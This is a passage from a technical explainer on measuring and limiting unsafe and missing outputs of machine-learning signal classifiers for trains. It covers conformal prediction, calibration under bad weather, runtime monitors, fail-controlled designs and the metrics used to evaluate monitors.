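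SafeML is a set of statistical measures for this purpose. *Keep your Distance* (2022) describes how it works:

1. During training, developers store the distribution of each feature for each class.
2. In service, the system collects inputs until it has enough for a comparison.
3. It calculates the distance between the distribution of the collected inputs and the stored one.
4. If the distance is below a threshold, the system trusts the classifier's outputs.

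The result applies to the whole group of inputs. One foggy image among a hundred clear ones would hardly change it.

In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) apply the method to individual images of traffic signs. They calculate the Wasserstein distance between an image's values and those in the training data, which is how far the values in one distribution would have to move, on average, to match the other. If an image's brightness values are all 0.1 higher than those in the training data, the distance is 0.1. They then repeatedly draw samples from the training data. The p-value is the share of these samples that are at least as far from the training data as the image is. If it is 0.01 or less for the red, green or blue values, the system treats the output as unreliable. The system combines this result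 with other information, such as the distance to the vehicle in front, in a Bayesian network, which models how the probabilities of several events depend on each other.

A p-value measures how unusual the image is. It does not estimate u(x), because a classifier may classify an unusual image correctly. To get a probability, an assessor would have to count unsafe outputs on labelled images. If the classifier gave unsafe outputs for 20 of 1,000 flagged images and 2 of 20,000 unflagged ones, the estimates would be 2% and 0.01%. The colour distributions also omit pixel positions, so shuffling all the pixels of an image would make the signal unreadable but leave the distance unchanged.

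Other methods measure distance using the features that the classifier computes, which depend on how the pixels are arranged. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that this approach is fundamentally flawed because a classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes. The conference version, *Position: Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection*, gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs, which may confidently mislabel an aeroplane that has a feature typical of either animal. Similarly, a signal classifier could mistake a green shop sign for a green signal and place it close to the training data.

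The objection is convincing for objects outside the known classes, but some published results exaggerate the problem. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one benchmark had included a class from the training data among the supposedly unfamiliar inputs. After the correction, the probability that a detector ranks an unfamiliar input as more unusual than a familiar one rose from 0.326 to 0.911. Developers can also use features from a large general-purpose image model, as *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) does for changes in lighting and weather. Such a model has learned to distinguish far more than red from green, so a detector that uses its features may flag the shop sign. The detector's score still measures unfamiliarity, and developers have to convert it into a probability of an unsafe output.

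### Dividing the input space into cells

Dong and colleagues estimate an error probability for each small region of the input space. Their average over the operational profile appeared earlier as an example of U. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the input space into cells so small that all the inputs in a cell have the same true class.
2. Estimate from operational data how often inputs fall into each cell.
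3. Draw random inputs from each cell, run the classifier on them, and calculate the share that it gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its frequency and add up the results.

The third step uses the error rate in an input's cell as the estimate for that input. Counting only red points classified as green gives u(x).

The first step relies on an observation about real image datasets, which Zhao, Huang and colleagues call r-separation in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components*. Images of different classes are at least 2r apart, so a cell smaller than r should not contain two classes. In the artificial dataset from the Siemens contest, Dong and colleagues estimated r as 0.004013 and chose cells with sides of 0.004. For signals, the assumption is weakest where misreadings are most likely, because a red and a green signal can produce almost the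 same image in thick fog.

The method also needs the true class of each cell to count errors. If a cell contains labelled data, Dong and colleagues use that label. If it is empty, they run the classifier on random points in the cell and take the majority result as the true class. If the classifier is wrong throughout an empty cell, the majority is wrong too, and the calculated error rate is zero. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that treating the majority result as the true class is a strong assumption where such regions exist.

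Their results for three artificial datasets suggest that the effect may be large:

| Dataset | Error rate on the test set | Estimate from the cells |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens contest | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

If the test sets follow the operational profile, as the method assumes, both columns estimate the same probability. Dong and colleagues attribute the lower figures to the classifiers' robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change the output. But the gap is widest for the sparse data, where most cells are presumably empty. One would also expect this if wrong majorities caused many errors to be missed. The calculated upper confidence limit does not include this uncertainty. For the contest data, the limit is 0.490%, far below the error rate on the test set.

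For images, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues therefore compress the images to 8 or 16 numbers to estimate the operational profile, and test only a random sample of small regions around known images. This can be enough to estimate an average such as U, but a new image from a moving train will almost never fall into a region they have tested.

The system could test the region around the new image when the image arrives, but this calculation took almost 7 seconds per region for a standard set of tiny photographs. The test would also show only whether the output is stable, not whether it is correct, because the true class is unknown. Zhao, Huang and colleagues point out that a classifier that outputs "dog" for every input is perfectly robust.

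### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of classes instead of one, and guarantees how often the set contains the true class. A developer who accepts a miss rate α of 1% could proceed as follows:

1. Take 999 labelled images that were not in the training data.
2. Note the score that the classifier gives to the true class of each image.
3. Use the tenth-lowest of these scores as the threshold.
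4. For a new image, include every class whose score is at least as high as the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.05, an image with scores of 0.91 for green and 0.09 for red gets the set "green or red", and a monitor would withhold the output. An image with scores of 0.98 and 0.02 gets only "green".

The set contains the true class with a probability of at least 1 − α for any classifier, even a badly calibrated one. The only condition is that the new image and the 999 labelled ones are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the 1,000 images is equally probable. The score of the new image's true class is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores, so it is among the ten lowest with a probability of 1%.

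If the developer calibrates on red signals only, the guarantee directly limits unsafe outputs. A system that outputs "green" only when "green" is the sole label in the set will do so for at most 1% of red signals.

This limit applies to an average, like U, and not to u(x). Suppose 1% of red signals are in thick fog and the classifier confidently reads all of them as green, but makes no other mistakes. The guarantee holds, although u(x) is 1 for every red signal in fog. A small set shows that the scores are clear-cut, but the output for that image can still be unsafe.

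A stricter guarantee needs more data. The developer needs at least 1/α − 1 labelled images, because with fewer the prediction set must always include every class. For an α of 10⁻⁴, this is 9,999 images of red signals, a third of what the zero-failure rule requires. The number is lower because the guarantee also averages over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. For any one set of 9,999 images, there is still a 5% chance that the true miss rate is above 3 × 10⁻⁴, consistent with the zero-failure rule. For the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁹ derived earlier, the developer would need 200 million images of red signals.

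*Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) applies conformal prediction to images taken from a train driver's perspective. It enlarges the box that a detector draws around a signal so that the box contains the whole signal with a chosen probability. A follow-up, *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, adds a variant that limits the average of other kinds of loss, such as the proportion of objects missed. The guarantees in both papers concern where the signal is, so they do not limit how often a system classifies a red signal as green.

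### Shifted conditions and rare classes

All these methods become less reliable when conditions in service differ from those in the labelled data. According to *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ovadia and colleagues established this in 2019 for uncertainty estimates in general. Measurements from 2026 show the same problem in driving.

In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on clear images of traffic signs and tested it with increasingly severe artificial weather. In the heaviest rain, its accuracy was 57.9% and its expected calibration error was above 30%. If the network was overconfident throughout, its average confidence score must have been close to 90%. Training on simulated bad weather reduced the calibration error to about 21%, which is still far too high for a monitor that relies on the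 scores.

Beemelmanns and colleagues corrected the scores of their detectors on normal driving data, then disturbed the sensor data in ten ways, for example with simulated snow. These are the expected calibration errors in percent, averaged over the object classes:

| Correction | Camera, normal | Camera, disturbed | LiDAR, normal | LiDAR, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
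| One for all classes | 7.5 | 12.0 | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Separate for each class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Separate, with distance adjustment | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

Even the best corrections left errors more than twice as large under disturbance as in normal conditions. The distance adjustment changes the correction when an object's features are unlike those of correctly detected objects in the training data. It helped only slightly under disturbance. It helped more with the camera detector calibrated in Boston and tested in Singapore, reducing the error from 5.1% to 3.6%.

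The table also shows that a single correction for all classes fits rare classes badly, because common objects dominate it. Separate corrections solve this only if there is enough data for each class. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) took detectors trained on clear-day images and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Their fog test images contained 2,134 cars but only 23 buses. Even if a detector had found all 23 buses, the upper 95% limit for its miss rate would have been about 12%.

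Conformal guarantees fail in the same way, because images from a foggy morning are not exchangeable with images from clear days. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) set a detector's threshold, aiming to miss at most 20% of road objects on average. The detector missed 25.1% in fog with a single threshold for all weather, and 28–36% at night with a threshold calibrated on clear days.

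Setting a separate threshold for each condition brought the results back within the 20% limit, but at night it produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. The system also has to identify the current condition, and the methods Taylor and colleagues tried for estimating the weather from camera images could not reliably detect fog.

*Predicted Class Correction (2026)* tested a threshold chosen on clear photographs on artificially degraded ones. In severe fog, the set of predicted classes contained the true class for only 36% of images. It was empty for another 26%, which a monitor can treat as no output. For the remaining 38%, it contained only wrong classes, and nothing in the output would have alerted the monitor.

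Comparable measurements for railways seem to be missing. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026) describes itself as the first benchmark suite for railway perception. Its five tasks include detecting tracks and objects, but not estimating how likely an output is to be wrong. To use such estimates, a railway would therefore have to measure calibration on its own lines, separately for red signals and for each kind of bad weather.

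## Adding a runtime monitor and recalculating both probabilities

How much a runtime monitor lowers U and raises A depends on what it checks and on whether it fails on the same inputs as the classifier.

### What a monitor can check

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, divide monitors into three kinds:

| Kind | What it checks | Example for a signal classifier |
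|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | whether the system is running under the conditions it was designed for | the train is on an approved line |
| Likeness to the training data | whether the input resembles the training images | the image is about as bright as the training images |
| Signs of model error | whether the classifier's internal signals or output look normal | the score for green is above 0.99 |

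Monitors of operating conditions usually apply fixed rules to data from other sensors, such as GPS, and developers can verify these rules in the conventional way. But the classifier can also misread a signal on an approved line in clear weather.

A monitor that compares images with the training data also blocks unusual images that the classifier would have classified correctly. Dario and colleagues treat detectors that use the classifier's internal features as checks for model error, because an unusual internal value can result from an unusual image or from the classifier's own mistake.

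They tried all three kinds on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data, and the network was wrong on 20.2% of them. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within a specified approach cone. Another compared four simple image properties, including brightness and saturation, with their usual ranges in the training images. The third stored the range of the network's last internal values for correct detections and rejected detections outside it. These are the results as percentages of all images:

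| Monitor | Wrong outputs withheld | Wrong outputs delivered | Correct outputs withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Training data | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Model error | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| Operating conditions and model error | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

The wrong outputs that each monitor withheld when used alone add up to 12.7%, and the monitors together withheld 9.7%. Dario and colleagues conclude from this small overlap that the three kinds of monitor complement each other.

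However, monitors that withheld outputs at random would also overlap little. They would withhold equal shares of the wrong and the correct outputs. The monitor of operating conditions withheld 23% of the wrong outputs and 20% of the correct ones, and the comparison with the training data withheld 20% and 19%, so both were hardly better than chance at finding errors. Only the check for model error was clearly better than chance, withholding 20% of the wrong outputs and 8% of the correct ones. Adding the comparison with the training data to the other two monitors blocked wrong outputs on another 2.3% of all images and correct outputs on another 10.8%, about the ratio that random withholding would give.

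The comparison with the training data withheld outputs much more often on damaged images. Under strong noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of the images. The comparison withheld every output, while the check for model error caught wrong outputs on only 4.7% of all images. But under moderate frosted-glass blur, the comparison withheld 16% of the wrong outputs and 22% of the correct ones, which is worse than chance. Dario and colleagues consider the availability their monitors achieve too low for safety-critical use.

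### Designs for fail-controlled classifiers

Khokhar and colleagues describe several ways to connect such checks to a classifier. With an input check, a separate program examines the image before the classifier runs. If it finds something unusual, the system gives no output and need not run the classifier. Some input checks use a network that compresses and restores the image, and the classifier then reads the cleaner, restored version.

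An output check runs after the classifier and withholds the output if the highest score is below a threshold, which takes almost no extra time. A safety wrapper can use the input, the output and, if they are accessible, the classifier's internal signals. In the experiments described below, the wrapper withholds an output if either an input check or an output check rejects it. It therefore delivers no more unsafe outputs than either check alone, but has at least as many absent outputs.

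A watchdog timer works with any classifier, but it detects only faults that change the running time, and developers must readjust it whenever the hardware changes.

The remaining designs combine several fail-controlled classifiers:

- Recovery blocks run them one after another. The system delivers the first output that a block does not withhold, and gives none if every block withholds.
- Voting runs them in parallel and delivers a class only if at least k of the n classifiers agree on it. In a weighted vote, classifiers that make fewer errors count for more.
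- Stacking also runs them all, then passes their outputs and trust scores to another trained classifier, which makes the decision.

Recovery blocks and voting have opposite effects on U and A. For two recovery blocks:

U = U₁ + P(block 1 withholds and block 2 gives an unsafe output)

A = P(both blocks withhold)

Here U₁ is the probability that block 1 gives an unsafe output. Block 2 cannot correct an output that block 1 has already delivered, so an additional block can only lower A and raise U, or leave them unchanged. A vote in which both classifiers must agree gives an unsafe output only if both do, but gives none whenever either withholds or they disagree. Suppose that at a red signal each classifier gives an unsafe output with a probability of 0.1% and no output with a probability of 5%, independently of the other:

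| Arrangement | Unsafe output | Absent output |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 0.1% | 5% |
| Two recovery blocks | 0.105% | 0.25% |
| Vote in which both must agree | 0.0001% | 9.9% |

Khokhar and colleagues recommend starting a chain of recovery blocks with classifiers that make few errors, even if they withhold many outputs, and ending it with classifiers that rarely withhold them. They also advise running fast classifiers first to keep the average running time short.

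### Calculating the new U and A

For an input x, let c(x) be the probability that the monitor withholds an unsafe output, and w(x) the probability that the classifier produces an output of any type and the monitor withholds it. The new probabilities are:

new u(x) = u(x) · (1 − c(x))

new a(x) = a(x) + w(x)

The averages follow the same pattern:

new U = U · (1 − C)

new A = A + φ

C is the monitor coverage, the fraction of all unsafe outputs in service that the monitor withholds. As in the table for fail-controlled classifiers, φ is the share of all inputs for which the monitor withholds an output. If the monitor makes some delivered outputs arrive too late, these also count towards A.

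The classifier in the earlier example read 10,000 signals and gave 20 unsafe outputs. Suppose developers add a monitor with these results:

| Classifier's reading | Without the monitor | Withheld | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9,900 | 300 | 9,600 |
| Safe-side error | 80 | 67 | 13 |
| Unsafe output | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Sum | 10,000 | 385 | 9,615 |

The coverage is 18/20, or 90%. U falls from 0.2% to 0.02%, and A rises from 0 to 3.85%. Of the 385 withheld readings, 300 were correct.

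The estimate of the coverage is much less certain than that of A because it rests on only 20 unsafe outputs. The monitor withheld 18 of them, which gives a lower 95% confidence limit of about 72% for the coverage. A monitor is harder to test when its classifier is better, because unsafe outputs are rarer. If U were 10⁻⁶ without the monitor, testers would need about 20 million signals to collect 20 unsafe outputs.

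The rise in A also differs from the rise in needless stops. If 1,000 of the 10,000 signals were red and the monitor withheld correct readings equally often at both colours, about 30 of the 300 withheld correct readings would be for red signals, where the train has to stop anyway, and 270 for green ones. Without the monitor, the 80 safe-side errors caused 80 needless stops. With the monitor, there are 350 needless stops, which include the 270 new ones and the original 80, 67 of which now result from a missing output instead of a wrong one.

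A train that passes eight green signals an hour would then stop needlessly about every 3 hours instead of every 14. The operator in the earlier example accepted one needless stop every 500 hours, so this monitor would be usable only if the system could recover most of the missing readings, for instance from later images.

Developers could also have the monitor check only "green" outputs, since a "red" output is never unsafe. U would stay the same, and A would fall from 3.85% to 2.88%. The number of needless stops would not change, however, because the classifier would still deliver its 80 safe-side errors. The system would also lose the chance to correct 67 of them, since it can react to a missing reading but not to a false "red".

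### When the monitor and the classifier fail on the same inputs

The formula for the new U is correct only if C is the coverage of the unsafe outputs that occur in service. An average of c(x) over all inputs can give a very different result. Suppose 90% of inputs are easy and 10% are hard:

| Inputs | Share | u(x) | c(x) | Contribution to the new U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.0000009 |
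| Hard | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |

The average of u(x) is 0.00109 and the average of c(x) is 94.1%, so multiplying the averages gives 0.00109 × 0.059, or 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. The true value is the sum of the last column, 5.0 × 10⁻⁴, which is almost eight times higher. Hard inputs cause 92% of the unsafe outputs, and the monitor catches only half of those. It therefore catches 54% of all unsafe outputs, not 94.1%.

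A tester could easily get the wrong figure. Planting artificial errors in images of every kind, in proportion to how often each kind occurs, gives 94.1%, while collecting the classifier's own misreadings from a test that follows the operational profile gives 54%.

Researchers of redundant software know this effect from systems with two channels, each of which can prevent an accident. Littlewood and Rushby give the probability that both channels fail on the same demand as:

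P(both fail) = pfd_A · pfd_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The first two quantities are the channels' average probabilities of failure on demand. The covariance of the difficulty functions θ_A and θ_B is positive if demands that are difficult for one channel tend to be difficult for the other. Here the two channels are the classifier and its monitor, so u(x) and 1 − c(x) replace θ_A and θ_B. The product is 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ and the covariance is 4.4 × 10⁻⁴, so most of the new U comes from the covariance.

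The covariance can also be negative. If the monitor withheld 99% of the unsafe outputs on hard inputs and 93.6% on easy ones, its average coverage would again be 94.1%, but U would be only 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. Good coverage in fog is therefore more useful to developers than good average coverage.

In practice, shared failures are common. Khokhar and colleagues compared two image classifiers, DenseNet121 and InceptionV3, each with an output check. Averaged over three datasets, the checked classifiers delivered wrong outputs for 5.1% and 6.5% of images. If these errors were independent, both classifiers would be wrong on about 0.3% of images, but the measured figure was about 4%. Differences between the datasets can't explain this, because even if all the errors came from one dataset, independent errors would coincide on at most 1% of all images. Both classifiers also withheld their outputs on the same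 23% of images, when 9% would be expected if they did so independently. This overlap limits how much a second recovery block can reduce A.

Shared sensor data is an obvious cause of such failures. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, which resulted from a poor algorithm for removing spikes from sensor data. They point out that processing sensor data can be a single point of failure in systems whose other parts are diverse. A monitor that examines the same camera image as the classifier has this weakness.

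For one type of system, Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance altogether. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power plant in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of software, while the other is hard-wired and so simple that its design may contain no faults at all. If p_A is the probability that the complex system fails on a demand, and p_B the probability that the simple one is not perfect, then:

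P(both fail) ≤ p_A · p_B

The argument has three steps:

1. The plant is unprotected only if the complex system fails and the simple one is imperfect.
2. As a cautious assumption, an imperfect simple system fails whenever the complex one does.
3. Whether the simple system contains a fault does not vary from one demand to the next, so it gives no information about whether the complex system will fail on a particular demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

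If p_A is 10⁻³ and p_B is 10⁻², the bound is 10⁻⁵. But an assessor does not know the two values exactly, and beliefs about them may depend on each other, so multiplying two best guesses is not always safe.

This result is of little use for a learned monitor, because nobody could plausibly claim that such a monitor never lets an unsafe output through. A simple rule might be perfect at a narrower task, such as withholding every "green" on a closed section of track. The bound would then cover only misreadings on that section.

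### Experiments with fail-controlled classifiers

Khokhar and colleagues tested several designs in 2024 and a wider range in 2025. They counted all errors, not only unsafe ones. Three of their datasets are tables of measurements that a classifier labels as normal or anomalous. The anomalies are attacks on a computer network in CICIDS18, air and oil leaks in a metro system in MetroPT, and software errors in ARANCINO. To simulate unknown situations, they removed some kinds of anomaly from the training data but kept them in the test data.

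The following results from 2025 are for a random forest. The input check used another group of decision trees, and the output check rejected scores below 0.8. The shares of correct outputs withheld are calculated from Khokhar and colleagues' figures.

| Dataset | Design | Errors withheld | Correct outputs withheld | Absent outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS18 | Input check | 79% | 14% | 22% |
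| CICIDS18 | Output check | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MetroPT | Input check | 99.8% | 0.1% | 13% |
| MetroPT | Output check | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ARANCINO | Input check | 70% | 2.4% | 6.6% |
| ARANCINO | Output check | 10% | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| ARANCINO | Safety wrapper | 78% | 4.7% | 9.2% |

The output check did badly partly because one threshold does not suit every classifier. The forest's scores were almost always above 0.8, and a single decision tree gave every output a score of 1, so the check withheld none of the tree's outputs. With logistic regression, a simpler statistical classifier, the check withheld 93% of the errors on CICIDS18 but also 52% of the correct outputs.

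In 2024, Khokhar and colleagues also set a separate threshold for each classifier, chosen to withhold about 15% of its outputs on validation data. For the random forest on CICIDS18, this method withheld 68% of the errors and only 1.5% of the correct outputs, which is arguably better than the input check. On MetroPT it withheld only 9% of the errors, presumably because the forest classified the unknown oil leaks as normal with high confidence.

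The 2025 image tests used photographs of flowers, faces and food, some of which the researchers had altered. On average across the three datasets, DenseNet121 with an input check delivered wrong outputs for 18.1% of images and withheld 3.2% of its outputs. With an output check, it delivered wrong outputs for 5.1% and withheld 32.7%. These figures imply that the output check blocked 72% to 76% of the wrong outputs and 21% to 24% of the correct ones.

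Weak classifiers lost more of their outputs. In the 2024 tests, the AlexNet network was wrong on 40.8% of the images in a ten-class dataset. A safety wrapper reduced this to 13.9%, but the share of correct outputs fell from 59.2% to 33.7%, and the system gave no output for more than half of the images.

Among the combined designs, voting left the fewest errors overall. Stacking was the only one that increased the number of correct outputs, and it did so only on tabular data. The deciding classifier learned there that when the other classifiers withheld their outputs, the input was usually an anomaly. This made it almost perfect on MetroPT. A stacked signal classifier might learn to output "red" whenever its components withhold. That would be safe, but it would turn absent outputs into readings that the rest of the system cannot recognise as doubtful.

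The Florence group also tested SPROUT, a program that combines up to nine measures of uncertainty. Its best result was for logistic regression on a dataset of network attacks, where the classifier was wrong on 22.63% of inputs. SPROUT withheld 22.64% of the outputs and left no errors in the rest, so almost everything it withheld was wrong.

The researchers trained SPROUT on three image datasets and tested it on a fourth. It reduced AlexNet's errors on food photographs from 16.7% to 3.3%, and caught almost all errors on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs. It made little difference on flowers and faces. With SPROUT, classification took about four times as long for tables and five times for images. On a train, some outputs might therefore arrive too late and add to A.

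### Behaviour on unknown inputs

Khokhar and colleagues also measured how often each design withheld its output on unknown inputs alone. For the tables, these were the kinds of anomaly missing from the training data, and for the images, the altered photographs:

| Design | CICIDS18 | ARANCINO | MetroPT | Faces | Flowers | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input check | 83% | 82% | 100% | 99% | 83% | 86% |
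| Output check | 0% | 4% | 0% | 90% | 32% | 26% |
| Safety wrapper | 78% | 50% | 98% | 100% | 87% | 89% |
| Recovery blocks | 73% | 48% | 98% | 82% | 19% | 12% |
| Voting | 83% | 82% | 100% | 90% | 37% | 25% |
| Stacking | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 22% | 20% |

Designs with an input check seem far better here, but there is reason for caution. The input checker is itself a classifier that separates familiar from unknown inputs, and such a classifier normally learns from examples of both. Khokhar and colleagues do not state whether its training examples included the same kinds of unknown input as the test. If they did, the high figures are weak evidence that the checker would detect kinds of input absent from its training.

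The image results are also inconsistent. The paper gives the share of altered test images as 40% in one place and 20% in another. Even if the share was 20%, an input check that withheld outputs for at least 83% of the altered images would have withheld at least about 17% of all outputs, but the paper reports that an average of 3.2% were withheld.

A low figure is not always a failure either. Stacking never withheld an output on the unknown oil leaks in MetroPT, but its accuracy was nearly perfect, so it must have correctly labelled most of them as anomalies.

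### Which designs suit systems that tolerate silence

Khokhar and colleagues consider fail-controlled classifiers a good match for railways because railway equipment already tolerates missing messages. Aerospace systems cannot stop, so they must keep working without a classifier's output or get it another way.

They recommend the input check for systems that can tolerate more absent outputs, and recovery blocks for systems where accuracy has priority. The first recommendation fits their results on tabular data better than those on images, where the input check left most errors in place. A safety wrapper or a vote seems more suitable for a camera that reads signals. The vote could require all classifiers to agree on "green" but stop the train if any one of them outputs "red".

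Recovery blocks suit a system that needs an output nearly every time, but they can lose most of the safety benefit of monitoring. In the image tests, a chain ending with a classifier that seldom withheld its output behaved much like DenseNet121 without a monitor, with few absent outputs and many errors. The chain is also slowest on difficult inputs, because it runs several classifiers in turn. Developers should therefore check that it meets the deadline when every block runs, since the average running time would not show late outputs in fog.

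## Measuring the trade-off and choosing the monitor's threshold

Most monitors compute a number for each output, such as the estimated probability that it is unsafe, and withhold the output if the number is above a threshold. With a lower threshold, the monitor withholds more outputs, which reduces U and raises A. The threshold therefore determines how much availability the system gives up for safety.

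### The curve of U against A

Developers run the classifier and the monitor once on a labelled test set and store the results. They can then calculate U and A for every possible threshold and plot one against the other to see the available trade-offs.

The table below extends the earlier invented example to a million signals, 10% of them red. The monitor checks only "green" outputs, and the threshold applies to the estimated probability that the signal is really red. The row for 0.01 describes the monitor that withheld 18 of 20 unsafe outputs.

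| Threshold | A | U | Outputs withheld per unsafe output removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 0.2% | |
| 0.1 | 0.40% | 0.1% | 4 |
| 0.01 | 2.88% | 0.02% | 31 |
| 0.001 | 8.88% | 0.004% | 375 |
| 0.0001 | 20.88% | 0.0005% | 3,400 |
| Withhold every "green" | 89.40% | 0 | 137,000 |

The last column compares each row with the one above it. The first step withholds four outputs for each unsafe one removed, and the last withholds 137,000. Such curves are steep at first and then flatten, because a good monitor withholds the most doubtful outputs first.

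If the estimates are accurate, the slope at any point equals the threshold. When the monitor withholds an output whose probability of being unsafe is 0.01, A rises by one output and the number of unsafe outputs falls by 0.01 on average. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) traces this relationship to Chow's 1970 work, which founded the theory of classifiers that can withhold an output.

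A monitor that withheld "green" outputs at random would produce a straight line from the first row to the last. At an A of 2.88%, its U would be 0.194%, compared with 0.02% for the monitor in the table. A monitor whose point lies near the straight line is little better than withholding outputs at random.

No threshold in the table meets both limits. At a threshold of 0.0001, the system gives 5 unsafe outputs per 100,000 red signals, ten times the limit derived earlier for a train with an independent barrier. It also gives no output at 23% of green signals, while the operator in that example accepts only 0.025%. These developers therefore need a better classifier or monitor, or a way to combine several images.

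The strict end of the curve is estimated from very few events. Five unsafe outputs in a million signals give an upper 95% limit of about 10.5 per million, roughly twice the observed rate.

Two monitors' curves can cross, so one may be better at an A of 10% and the other at 0.1%. Comparing monitors at the highest A that the operator tolerates is therefore safer than comparing the areas under their curves. The area, which researchers often use, averages over many values of A that no railway would accept.

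### The risk-coverage curve

Machine-learning papers on selective prediction, their term for classification with the option to withhold an output, usually plot a risk-coverage curve instead. Coverage here is the share of outputs delivered, which is 1 − A if no outputs are late or lost, and is unrelated to monitor coverage. Risk is the selective risk defined earlier, the error rate among delivered outputs.

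Multiplying the two gives U only if the risk counts unsafe outputs alone, and most published curves count every error. In the invented example, the classifier also makes 8,000 safe-side errors per million signals, which the monitor never withholds because they are "red" outputs:

| Threshold | Coverage | Unsafe outputs among those delivered | All errors among those delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100% | 0.2% | 1.00% |
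| 0.01 | 97.1% | 0.021% | 0.84% |
| 0.0001 | 79.1% | 0.0006% | 1.01% |

The strictest threshold removes 99.75% of the unsafe outputs, but it appears to make the system slightly worse if you look only at the last column.

### Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost

In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) propose three measures that let an assessor define what counts as dangerous. They object that selective prediction cannot represent the harm of withholding a good output.

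Their method gives every situation two values. The safety return is the total safety score of everything that happens after the output, and the mission return is the total progress the system makes towards its task. For an input x, let S₀(x) be the safety return without a monitor, S₁(x) the return with the monitor, and S*(x) the return if every output were correct. M₀(x) and M₁(x) are the mission returns without and with the monitor. With Q(x) as the share of each input in service, the three measures are:

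Safety Gain: SG = Σ Q(x) [S₁(x) − S₀(x)]

Residual Hazard: RH = Σ Q(x) [S*(x) − S₁(x)]

Availability Cost: AC = Σ Q(x) [M₀(x) − M₁(x)]

Adding the first two cancels S₁(x):

SG + RH = Σ Q(x) [S*(x) − S₀(x)]

The right-hand side is the hazard of the system without a monitor, so a monitor can only move hazard from one measure to the other. An assessor who knows the hazard without a monitor needs to measure only one of the two.

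Nobody can calculate the returns exactly, because they depend on everything the system and its surroundings do afterwards. Guerin and colleagues therefore replace them with approximations on a labelled dataset. In the simplest version, the safety return is 0 if the system delivers a wrong output and 1 otherwise. The mission return is 0 if the monitor withholds a correct output and 1 otherwise. The measures then become counts, divided by the number of inputs:

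- SG is the share of inputs with a wrong output that the monitor withholds.
- RH is the share with a wrong output that the system delivers.
- AC is the share with a correct output that the monitor withholds.

Dividing SG by the classifier's error rate gives the ε drop used for fail-controlled classifiers.

The simple version counts all errors equally. Guerin and colleagues point out that reading a speed limit of 30 as 20 is much less serious than reading a stop sign as a speed limit of 30. If the safety return is 0 only for unsafe outputs, SG + RH equals U without the monitor and RH equals U with it. For the earlier test with 10,000 signals, in which the monitor checked every output, the two definitions give:

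| What counts as a hazard | SG | RH | SG + RH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every error | 0.0085 | 0.0015 | 0.0100 |
| Unsafe outputs only | 0.0018 | 0.0002 | 0.0020 |

AC is 0.03 under both definitions, because the monitor withheld 300 correct readings. A rose by more, 0.0385, because it also counts the 85 errors the monitor withheld. If the operator cares about needless stops, the mission return should instead be 0 for each needless stop. AC is then 0.027, because needless stops rose from 80 to 350.

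### How the definition of a hazard changes the result

Guerin and colleagues tested two monitors with a small network that correctly classified 79% of the normal test images in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. They also made copies of the test images with altered brightness. One monitor checked the features that the classifier computes for unusual values. The other used features from an auto-encoder, a network trained to compress and restore images.

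With every wrong output as a hazard, the results were:

| Monitor | SG | RH | AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-encoder features | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 |
| Classifier features | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 |

The auto-encoder monitor removed more hazard but reduced availability about twice as much, so it isn't obvious which monitor is preferable. Guerin and colleagues then counted every altered image that the monitor accepted as a hazard, whether or not the classifier got it right. Under this definition, they report a much higher Safety Gain for the auto-encoder monitor, which makes it look like the clear choice for anyone mainly concerned with hazard. It has the higher Safety Gain under both definitions, so changing the definition did not reverse the ranking on that measure.

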